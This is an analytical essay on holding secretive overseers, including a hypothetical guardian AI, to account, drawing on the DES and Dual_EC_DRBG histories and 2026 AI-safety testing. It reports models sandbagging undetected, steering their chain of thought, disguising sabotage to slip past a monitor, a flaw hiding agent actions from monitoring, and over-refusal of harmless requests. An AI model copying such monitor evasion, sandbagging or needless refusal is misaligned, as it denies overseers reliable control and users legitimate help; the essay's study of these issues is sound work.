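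The overseer can prove that restricted material is hazardous without revealing it if a computer can settle the question. Suppose the overseer has banned an article about a flaw in a bank's software. It could prove that it knows an input that makes the software release customers' passwords, without revealing the input, because running the software shows whether the input works. No program can settle whether the chemist's method would help someone build a weapon. The overseer could run a simulation and prove what it produced, but the chemist would then have to trust the simulation.

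The warhead method proves only that two things are the same, so it doesn't solve this problem. If the reference were a dummy, an identical dummy would pass. The method could help with a known hazard, by showing that the chemist's compound matches one that experts have already judged dangerous. A new hazard has no trusted reference to match, so a person, or perhaps another AI, has to understand the danger and make the first judgement.

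To show that a restriction is no stricter than necessary, the overseer could commit to a list of milder options, such as cutting one passage or restricting the readership, with a risk score for each. It could then prove that it chose the mildest option whose score was low enough. This would show that it had considered alternatives, but not that it had scored them sensibly or thought of all the good ones.

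**Need for secrecy.** A proof is least useful for showing that a reason must stay secret. Whether a reason is dangerous to state depends on what other people already know and could work out, and the overseer's file doesn't contain that information. The overseer might prove that its reason doesn't appear word for word in any published paper, but specialists might know the same thing in other words. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the evidence but reveals that the statement is true, which can itself be the secret. In Bostrom's thought experiment about Szilard, the statement "anyone can make a nuclear explosion with household materials" was most of what Szilard needed to hide.

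The overseer could prove that it had applied the same hidden test to every paper in its log, and that the test ignored authors' names and employers. It could also give outsiders less reason to suspect its choice of decoys, the 31 harmless methods it forbids alongside the dangerous one to hide which is which. Before choosing any decoys, it would commit to a secret number, and a public lottery would then supply another. The overseer would use both numbers to pick the decoys at random, and prove that it had done so without revealing which of the 32 forbidden methods was dangerous. It then couldn't choose a method as a decoy to hurt a rival of its friends' company, though it could still falsely designate the rival's method as the dangerous one.

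## Can later disclosure hold today's decision-maker to account?

Later disclosure might show the chemist that the overseer's file is true, which a mathematical proof can't do. Once other people have discovered a danger, the overseer can safely explain why it kept quiet, and outsiders can check the explanation. Two American encryption standards show how differently this can turn out. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, influenced both without explaining why, and people suspected a trap both times. They were mostly wrong about one standard and, on strong evidence, right about the other.

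### Tables that nobody would explain

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt its cash machines' messages. That work led to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data. The government published every step of the cipher, including eight lookup tables called S-boxes, but IBM wouldn't fully explain how it had chosen the numbers in the tables. When cryptographers complained at a workshop in September 1977, IBM replied that the NSA had asked it not to disclose some sensitive information from the agency's tests.

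Critics suspected that the NSA had planted a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only it could use. Senate staff investigated in private, interviewing people at the NSA, IBM and elsewhere and analysing more than 200 pages of documents. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes but hadn't tampered with the design. The summary gave no technical reason for the S-boxes, so critics had to take the senators' word that there had been no tampering.

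The technical reason emerged only after Eli Biham, Adi Shamir and other researchers outside the government rediscovered an attack called differential cryptanalysis and published it around 1990. The attacker has a machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a way he has chosen, and tracks how the difference changes inside the cipher. Before each table, DES flips the message bits wherever the secret key has a 1. It flips both messages in the same places, so the key doesn't affect the difference between them. If a table turns one difference into another too predictably, the attacker can eventually work out the key.

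The DES tables resisted this attack much better than random ones would have, according to an encyclopedia article hosted by SolarSPELL, a digital library. Coppersmith, who had helped design the cipher, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). His team knew about the technique by 1974. One of their rules was that, among the 32 pairs of inputs with a given difference, no more than eight could produce the same output difference. Biham and Shamir estimated that an attacker would need the encryptions of about 160 trillion messages he had chosen.

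IBM had kept quiet because explaining the tables would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, which would have narrowed the United States' lead in codebreaking. The reason was hazard-revealing, and claim 4, the need for secrecy, was true. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but readers can check what he said about the tables by testing his rules on the numbers the government published in 1977.

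The secrecy still had a drawback. Researchers used differential methods to attack versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. FEAL's designers might have made it stronger if they had known what IBM knew.

### The complaint that held up

Critics also objected that the 56-bit DES key was too short. It allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys, and an attacker with a fast enough machine can try them all. According to the article SolarSPELL hosts, the NSA wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the attacker's work, so removing eight made the search 256 times easier.

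The Senate committee cleared the NSA of tampering and, in the same paragraph, confirmed that the agency had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". It also reported that most of the scientists it consulted thought DES would be secure enough for five to ten years. One scientist at a 1976 workshop had predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every key within a day.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. The five-to-ten-year estimate may have been sound, but by then the standard was 21 years old. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes an NSA evaluator named George, who said his colleagues hadn't expected DES to last so long, so they hadn't planned for lengthening the key.

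The NSA's secrecy about the tables therefore hid a strength, while the weakness it had argued for was public. An auditor giving a single verdict on the agency's whole role in DES would have been partly wrong.

### Constants with no stated origin

Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys that nobody can guess. In June 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the bureau that had adopted DES, approved four methods of generating them. The NSA had supplied two of the methods. One of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, relies on fixed numbers, or constants, and NIST didn't explain in the standard where they came from.

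In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever produced the constants could have produced a matching secret number at the same time. Anyone with that number could predict the rest of the generator's output from a small sample. In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, Schneier (2007) told *Wired* readers not to use the method "under any circumstances". He acknowledged that nobody outside could know whether the NSA had the secret number, and that nobody could prove it didn't. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence anyone had the number, and it kept the method in the standard.

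Some people inside the process had worried about this earlier. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces emails from October 2004 in which John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where one of the constants came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the method at a NIST workshop, replied that it could have been generated in a way that made it much harder for anyone to know a matching secret. He wrote that the NSA had blocked that idea and that he wasn't allowed to discuss it publicly. NIST later added instructions for users to generate their own constants, but it advised against doing so and refused to certify products that used them.

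In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST (2013) promptly told people to stop using the method and conceded that the standard hadn't described where the constants came from. NIST (2014) removed the method from a draft of the revised standard, and Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) announced the final version without it. Reuters also reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products.

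The NSA still hasn't given a full explanation. Reyzin (2015) published a letter from cryptographers complaining that an article by the NSA's Michael Wertheimer implied there was no back door without directly denying it. The blog post *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* points out that outsiders can't prove what the agency did because its method of choosing the constants is classified. The post compares their position to that of people who sue over secret surveillance.

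### Telling the cases apart at the time

Official assurances wouldn't have helped an outsider tell these cases apart. Richard George, the evaluator who vouched for DES in 2011, also defended Dual_EC_DRBG in 2014. He said that the NSA had wanted it for its own use and had expected everyone else to avoid something so slow. An outsider had better evidence in the designs themselves:

| Question | DES in 1977 | Dual_EC_DRBG in late 2007 |
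|---|---|---|
| Had anyone shown how a trap could work? | No | Yes |
| Was it better than the alternatives? | Officials judged it the best cipher submitted | No, it was far slower and its output was slightly biased |
| Would random numbers have served as well as the unexplained ones? | Outsiders couldn't tell | Yes, and the standard explained how to make them |

The last question matters most, because a designer who only needs random-looking numbers can generate them with a rule that anyone can check. Suppose NIST had run the sentence "First constant for the 2006 standard" through a hash function and used the result to generate a constant. Anyone could have repeated the calculation, and the NSA couldn't have built the constant around a secret number. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, confirms that NIST's standards included a way for whoever chose the constants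 to prove that they didn't know a back door, but apparently nobody ever used it.

A designer can sometimes rig even a public rule. If one constant in a million has a weakness that only he recognises, he can try a few million sentences and publish one that produces a weak constant. Numbers he had no part in choosing, such as the first digits of pi or the result of a later public lottery, are safer.

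This demand would have backfired with DES. Tables made from the digits of pi would have been weaker against differential cryptanalysis, so IBM would have been right to refuse, but it couldn't have said why. A refusal is damning only if outsiders can see that a random choice would work just as well. The 2006 standard showed this by telling users how to make new constants. The NSA said it wanted existing devices to still qualify for certification, but Bernstein and colleagues argue that NIST could have certified those devices and still recommended different constants to everyone else.

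The chemist could use the same test on her overseer. If the overseer needs to choose one of five equally qualified experts to examine her paper, it can draw lots in public without revealing anything dangerous. If it insists on choosing the expert itself, she has some reason to be suspicious.

### Getting the explanation out

The public learned the reason for DES's design because other researchers rediscovered the technique behind it, and learned about Dual_EC_DRBG because of a leak. An overseer's rules could make a later explanation depend less on luck.

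A ban could expire on a set date unless the overseer renews it, so that the chemist may publish if officials forget her case. This works only if renewal takes some effort, since officials who can renew 1,000 bans with one signature probably will.

The rules could also require somebody new to review the ban every few years and check whether other scientists have since published the dangerous fact. But another review doesn't guarantee a change. American officials reaffirmed the DES encryption standard in 1983, 1988 and 1993, although its key looked weaker each time.

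The overseer could write down its reasons on the day of the ban and deposit a sealed copy with a court or archive, to stop officials from inventing a better reason later. Ordinary records can be poor. Kelsey says that when NIST investigated what had gone wrong with Dual_EC_DRBG, old drafts, minutes and internal analyses were often hard to find. Someone could steal the secret from the deposited copy, so the overseer could encrypt that copy, leave it with the archive and give the key to the court.

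Finally, the overseer could publish a commitment to the file, which would later expose any change to it. If IBM had published one for its design rules in 1977, Coppersmith wouldn't have had to rely partly on his memory when he described them in 1994. If the overseer later refuses to open the commitment, the court can still open the file if it was deposited there. A deadline alone may not be enough. For example, the government failed to publish the surveillance court's 2026 ruling on time.

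### What sixty good files prove

Suppose these rules work, and 20 years later auditors can read the overseer's old files. They draw 60 past bans at random and find that all 60 were justified. Some of the bans they didn't read may still have been unjustified.

If a share *p* of all the bans was unjustified, the chance of drawing 60 justified ones in a row is about (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. For a share of 5 per cent, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, so an overseer with at least that share of unjustified bans would pass the audit less than one time in 20. If all 60 bans prove justified, the auditors can be 95 per cent confident that the true share is below about 5 per cent.

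There is a handy shortcut for an audit that finds no unjustified bans: divide 3 by the number of files.

| Files drawn, all justified | Unjustified share is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of the 60 bans turns out to be unjustified, the limit rises to about 7.7 per cent. Even if all 60 are justified, nearly 50 in every 1,000 bans could still be unjustified.

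The auditors should judge a ban justified if the overseer had good grounds for it when it imposed the ban. When a leak would be catastrophic, an honest overseer may reasonably ban many papers that later prove harmless. The auditors can assess the overseer's grounds only if it wrote them down at the time.

### Files that never open

The calculation assumes that every ban has the same chance of entering the sample. But the public can't read a file whose secret is still dangerous.

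Suppose the overseer has issued 1,000 bans. The danger has passed in 600 cases, and the auditors draw their 60 files from those. If they find that all 60 bans were justified, that suggests no more than about 30 of the 600 were unjustified, but they learn nothing about the other 400. If all 400 were unjustified, as many as 43 per cent of all the bans could be unjustified.

A self-serving overseer could exploit this gap. If it has issued 50 bans to help its friends, it can declare the supposed dangers permanent, and public auditors will never see those files. The bias could also make an honest overseer look worse than it is, because dangers that pass quickly may have been doubtful from the start, while the strongest cases for secrecy stay sealed. Public auditors can't tell from the sample which of these is happening.

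Nuclear weapon design is an example of a secret that doesn't expire. An executive order that Barack Obama signed in 2009 provided for most historically valuable classified records to be opened after 25 years, but let agencies keep the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction secret even after 50. Restricted Data, the legal category that covered Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article, has no automatic expiry date. This is reasonable because a city is as vulnerable to a bomb design from 1952 as to a modern one, whereas cipher designers can defend against a new attack once they know about it.

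The overseer could at least publish the number of files it considers permanently dangerous, so people would notice if that number grew from 400 to 700. Auditors with security clearances could also sample those files in private and publish only how many bans were unjustified. The public would then have to trust the auditors, and more people would know the secrets.

### Too late for the people harmed

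Late disclosure does little for people who have already suffered. The families in *Reynolds* read the accident report about half a century after the crash and still couldn't reopen their case. If the chemist learns in 20 years that her overseer confused two compounds, somebody else may have published her method by then, and the official responsible may have retired. A legislature could require the overseer to compensate her with interest, since an agency usually outlasts its officials, but money wouldn't give her the career she might have had.

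Defenders of delayed disclosure reply that officials behave better when they know that somebody will later read the file. The best evidence comes from a very different body, the committee that sets American interest rates. Its members learned in 1993 that the public could read transcripts of their meetings after five years. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the discussions before and after this change. Less experienced members seemed to prepare more thoroughly afterwards, but they became less willing to challenge their colleagues. An overseer's staff might likewise write better files and argue less about what goes into them.

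The evidence from Dual_EC_DRBG is weaker, because NIST reformed itself only after the scandal. It promised to name NSA co-authors and answer every public comment, and it planned to hire more cryptographers. Kelsey thought the procedural changes might help but mostly wouldn't be enough to prevent a repeat. The NSA officials who blocked the checkable constant in 2004 probably expected their files to stay closed for decades.

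Most officials will still be in their careers five years after a decision, but often not after 25. Cleared auditors could check an overseer earlier by reading 60 of its 1,000 files, chosen at random, every year. If an official had issued one unjustified ban, the auditors would have about a 27 per cent chance of reading its file within five years. If the official had issued five, they would have about a 79 per cent chance of reading at least one of those files in that time.

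## What changes when an AI holds the knowledge?

An auditor with a security clearance can usually follow an old file, because people wrote it for other people to read. An AI overseer might have reasons that no auditor can follow. Nobody has built a guardian AI, but AI companies already run a weaker version of this arrangement. Their models have capabilities that the companies don't want every user to access, so the companies keep some details secret and train the models to refuse.

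### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first warned the public on 7 August 2026, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by 1 September the company had decided Astra did reach that level. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

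Most users got a version that refuses to do much of this. Astra's strongest cyber features went at first to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and OpenAI planned to give vetted defenders an access level called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, reports that when testers asked for a working demonstration of an exploit, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks with ordinary access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. Even with Daybreak Blue, it fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

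OpenAI explained the danger in general terms and withheld the specifics, much as the flu board had first recommended. The system card summarises a longer internal report and leaves out details that might help attackers. The company also tests its biological safeguards against three attack scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It didn't publish the scenarios because they might be information hazards, but it showed them to selected outsiders.

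Some of this secrecy should be temporary. In tests, Astra broke into a browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI told the makers about the flaws and withheld the products' names while some systems might still be unpatched. Once the makers have fixed the flaws, OpenAI can publish the details and anyone can check them. Secrecy about a new pathogen may have to last longer, because protecting people from it is harder than patching software.

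Outside testers could get past some of the refusals. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, received a version of Astra that would answer biological questions the public version refuses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can switch off developers' cyber filters because it is a trusted testing partner. AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But AISI's testing time was limited, and it couldn't complete the tests that would have shown how Astra uses those abilities as an agent carrying out long tasks with software tools. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, AISI reported that Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

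### What a refused user can do

Suppose the chemist asks Astra how to scale up her purification method, and OpenAI's system blocks the answer. The company restricts help with scaling up some processes because an attacker could use the same help. She may be one of the people the restriction stops by mistake.

SecureBio measured how often such mistakes happen, using its own list of questions. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. OpenAI's own biology test showed a smaller rise in refusals of harmless requests, from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent. Such mistakes also happen in computer security. Fortune (2026) gives the example of Astra treating someone as an attacker when they want to find and patch a flaw.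 It reports that Hugging Face, the AI company that OpenAI's agents had hacked in July, had already encountered such refusals.

The chemist's main remedy is trusted access, which OpenAI offers to eligible life sciences organisations. Individuals can also apply for the cybersecurity version after proving their identity. The application concerns who she is and what she is working on. Like SecureDNA's exemption tokens, trusted access gets her back to work without anyone having to decide whether the refusal was right or test the rule behind it. If OpenAI bans her account, she can appeal, but the company reviews its own decision.

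She also can't easily compare her treatment with anyone else's. OpenAI sets stricter limits for accounts it considers higher-risk, so two people can ask the same question and get different answers. The policy may be sensible, but it prevents her from checking claim 5, even-handedness, by asking a colleague to try.

A separate monitor pauses tasks when the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may see an explanation and decide whether to continue. If the user's own software is calling the model, the task stops. OpenAI can't always give a detailed explanation because it has promised some customers not to keep their data. In those cases it omits the explanation to protect privacy, not because disclosing the reason would be dangerous.

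### Admitting to a refusal

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both publish rules about what their models should tell a user when they hold something back. As of late 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec said that models should not, by default, mislead users by lying or by leaving out something that would materially change their understanding. But if a user probed for confidential instructions, the model was supposed to refuse without revealing anything about them, declining to "confirm or deny" what they contained, as the CIA does in its Glomar response.

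Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, requires the model to tell users what it can't help with, "even if not why", so that they can look for help elsewhere. Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons, but it mustn't give a deliberately weakened answer and pretend that it did its best.

In Pozen's terms, these rules keep refusals shallow, because the user knows that the model is withholding something. A guardian AI would have a strong reason to break them, because open refusals reveal information. Ten refusals can be enough to pick out one dangerous option among 1,024. A plausible wrong answer would protect the secret better, but the chemist might then spend a year on experiments that could never work, without knowing that she had anything to complain about. A rule against faked help is therefore worth keeping, even though it makes some secrets harder to protect.

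### What a developer may black out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and reports on new models. A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

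The words about what the reason allows cover cases where giving the reason would reveal the hazard. OpenAI could safely write that it had removed three attack scenarios because they would help attackers. A developer that had discovered something like Szilard's household bomb could safely say much less. Most redactions probably resemble the attack scenarios, so readers should be suspicious of a bare "removed for public safety."

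The law lets a developer redact text to protect a trade secret as readily as to protect the public, though the developer's justification must at least show which ground it relied on. The five-year period for keeping the full text suits software flaws better than pathogens, which may stay dangerous for decades. The developer doesn't have to publish the full text later, but if it published a cryptographic commitment to that text, a court could at least check that it had kept the original. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for the biggest companies.

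### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of its safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators will therefore examine the information in private, much like a cleared advocate reading a secret file, and publish their conclusions.

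The terms differ a good deal. The table draws on two Reuters articles, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (about a trial earlier in the year), and on UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. All the evaluators in the table are non-profits or research organisations.

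| Evaluator and company | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary of a 61-page report, with no right to reveal OpenAI's redactions independently |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Its findings, with redactions only in narrow categories |
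| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow questions | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Agreed claims, models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI has approved | Its conclusions, though OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. This unusual right in METR's terms lets it test claim 4, the need for secrecy, and whoever gives the verdict has usually read that material.

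SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report, has much less freedom. Information hazards are most serious in that chapter, so Anthropic has the best case there for checking a draft before publication. But outsiders also have the greatest need there for an evaluator who can say that a redaction went too far. Anthropic could keep its right to remove dangerous passages and still let SecureBio comment on the removals. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

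Under Apollo's agreement, if a member of staff reveals something in conversation, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and welcomes the programme, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

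In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages, and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Evaluators can ask to speak to more staff.

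In the summer trial, access allowed METR and Redwood to find a flaw that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. This is the same kind of gap as the FBI's unlogged searches. OpenAI reported that it had patched the flaws affecting its working safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators focus on a developer's specific safety claims, try to verify or falsify them, and report the results publicly. One claim Apollo will test at OpenAI is that models haven't tried to subvert their developers during internal use. An evaluator could test an overseer's five claims in the same way and report on each one separately.

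All this remains voluntary, and the companies choose the evaluators and set most of the terms. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consultancy it already does business with, for its evaluation work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

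### Two black boxes

Deeks's book *The Double Black Box* (2025) is about governments using AI for national security. Secrecy already makes that work a black box to the public. An AI system that nobody can fully explain puts a second box inside the first, so even officials with security clearances may not know why it marked a particular person as a threat. This weakens the secret reason-giving that Deeks had defended earlier, because officials who don't know the reasons for a decision can't record them.

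Her remedies rely on people who can see inside the outer box, such as government lawyers and congressional committees. For the riskiest uses, she looks to the rules on covert action, which require the president to approve an operation and notify Congress. Those people could still question the officials who chose the system, and could forbid its use. But with a guardian AI, they would have nobody to question about the secret, because no security clearance would give a person access to it.

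### What human overseers depend on

The checks on secretive human overseers have worked, when they have, because of at least five things:

- Reviewers could understand the evidence once they saw it.
- Several people knew the secret, and any of them could object or leak it.
- Evidence turned up from somewhere else.
- Someone other than the overseer kept records.
- The overseer had something to lose.

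The flu board already had trouble understanding the evidence, and it split over Fouchier's paper. A guardian AI might give its reviewers a 400-page argument about the chemist's third step in which every page looks reasonable and they can't detect the error on page 212. Sometimes they wouldn't need to follow the argument. The OpenAI staff who tested Astra didn't have to match its skill to see that its browser attack worked, because they could run the attack in a laboratory. But nobody can safely build a weapon to see whether the AI was right. Reviewers could therefore check some of a guardian AI's claims about software, but many fewer of its claims about weapons.

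Outsiders have often learned of a problem only through people who shared the secret. Snowden leaked the secret interpretation of section 215, and Kelsey asked where the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG came from. AI companies still employ people who can do the same, at some risk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. A guardian AI has no colleagues who know what it knows. Running several copies of it wouldn't provide the same check, because copies with the same training and goals would probably agree. Humans could restore the check only by learning the secret, which the arrangement is supposed to prevent.

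The designers of DES kept quiet about an attack they knew of, and were cleared of suspicion after Biham and Shamir rediscovered it. A guardian AI exists to prevent such rediscoveries. The better it does its job, the less likely anyone is to find out independently whether the danger was real, and so to vindicate the AI or expose it. People could still look for favouritism, because they would see what the AI had restricted and whom that affected.

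Independent records are easier to preserve. The builders could log everything that enters and leaves the AI on machines it doesn't control, and compare the log with what journals and laboratories report. The AI might still find a way around this. In one OpenAI test, researchers told Astra to secretly sabotage a copy of the company's systems. Astra sent requests to an unmonitored model and described the change as a harmless test, and a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions let the change through. Sabotage rarely got past that monitor, and Astra was following instructions. But the test shows why the logs shouldn't depend on the AI's own description of its actions.

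Sanctions depend on what the overseer wants to avoid. An official may fear prison, dismissal or a bad newspaper story, while a company may want to avoid a lawsuit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November cited 80 incidents of "loss of control". Humans have more power over an AI than any court has over an official, because they can retrain it or switch it off. But switching off a guardian AI might leave everyone unprotected against a danger that nobody else can identify, so the threat may be too drastic to use, like the FISA Court's power to end a whole surveillance programme. Milder penalties would be more believable. After a mistake about chemistry, for example, the AI might lose its power to ban chemistry papers without human approval.

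### What an AI makes easier to check

An AI is easier to hold to account than a person in one respect. Auditors can copy it and ask each copy the same question as if for the first time, whereas an official remembers what people asked him yesterday and can guess why they are asking again.

Auditors can test an AI for unfair treatment in a way no court could test a human official, by giving the same case to many copies of it. Suppose they give the chemist's paper to 100 copies under her own name, and to another 100 under the name of a well-connected laboratory. The first group bans it 60 times and the second 40 times. If the name made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance only about once in 200 such tests. The auditors would have strong evidence of unfair treatment without learning what makes the method dangerous.

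Repetition is much worse at catching an honest mistake. If three independent experts each have a 20 per cent chance of confusing two compounds, the chance that all three do so is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. Three copies of one AI may share the same misunderstanding, in which case the chance stays at 20 per cent however many copies are added.

Auditors could also invent papers and see which ones the AI bans, though it might recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this risk among the reasons that testing a finished model isn't enough. The auditors would have to keep the individual answers private, since the answers together could reveal the secret.

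One of today's most useful tests couldn't be used on a guardian AI. SecureBio and AISI learn what a model can do by testing a version without its refusals or filters. Without its refusals, a guardian AI would tell the tester exactly what it was supposed to hide. Every copy would also contain the secret and need guarding as closely as the original.

Auditors can also read part of what goes on inside an AI, most simply through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Recent results are discouraging, because models can sometimes control what they write there. When researchers told models to follow an odd rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of medium-length cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent. In one example, they asked Astra a question about a masked man on a white horse and told it to think about anything else.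 Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

A guardian AI that wanted to hide how much it knew could deliberately do badly on tests. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor with access to its chain of thought detected fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor detected nearly all of the deliberate mistakes by another model, Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's usual monitoring system had access to the models' answers as well as their reasoning, but it detected almost none of the deliberate mistakes by either model. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

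These experiments show what Astra can do when instructed, and in OpenAI's tests it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. In some other tests, monitors that saw its actions as well as its reasoning did much better, catching every attack on a planted target. Astra also couldn't secretly solve hard mathematics problems while working on something else. But AISI estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems about 31 minutes long without writing out any reasoning, compared with under four minutes for Sol. As that figure grows, the written reasoning will cover less of what the model works out.

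OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accepts that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought. The company already uses classifiers that read patterns in a model's internal activity and pause an answer that may be turning harmful. A similar tool might show whether a guardian AI's refusal to the chemist came with the same internal pattern as its refusals over known weapons, or with a pattern linked to her employer's name. That would help to separate an honest refusal from a self-serving one, but it wouldn't show whether the AI was sincerely mistaken about her compound. A tool that could settle that question might have to spell out the AI's reasons in full, and whoever read them would learn the secret.

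## Can auditors test whether an AI restricts only what it should?

Auditors can find some of an AI's mistakes without knowing its reasons. They can send it planted cases, which are test items with known right answers, submitted as if they were ordinary ones. For example, if a guardian AI vets chemistry papers, the auditors could write 100 harmless papers, submit them under invented names and count how many the AI bans.

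If the AI wrongly bans 2 per cent of harmless papers, each of the 100 harmless papers the auditors plant has a 98 per cent chance of getting through. The chance that all of them get through is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so the auditors have about an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrongful ban.

| Share of harmless papers the AI bans | Chance that 100 planted papers expose a wrongful ban | Planted papers needed for a 95% chance |
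|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 598 |
| 2% | 87% | 149 |
| 5% | 99% | 59 |

This works even if the AI's files are too dangerous ever to open, unlike checking a sample of past bans. But a ban on a planted paper is hard to interpret, because the AI is supposed to know about dangers that the auditors don't. They believe the paper is harmless, but so did the chemist. They can reduce the doubt by planting methods that thousands of laboratories have used for decades. But those are also the easiest to judge, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the AI judges new work well. And if the AI forbids some harmless methods as decoys, the test will count those bans as mistakes even though they were deliberate.

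### How often models refuse harmless requests

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind, run on 19 AI models in May 2026. The researchers, from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set described the same task and differed only in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, or a toxin or protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Each model received each request five times.

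| Model | Refusals, ordinary human proteins | Refusals, most dangerous targets | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5 |

The last column matters most, because a model can score well on dangerous requests by refusing everything. Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything, Mistral Large 3 refused almost nothing, and the target had little effect on either model's refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6, which had already refused every request in the most dangerous group.

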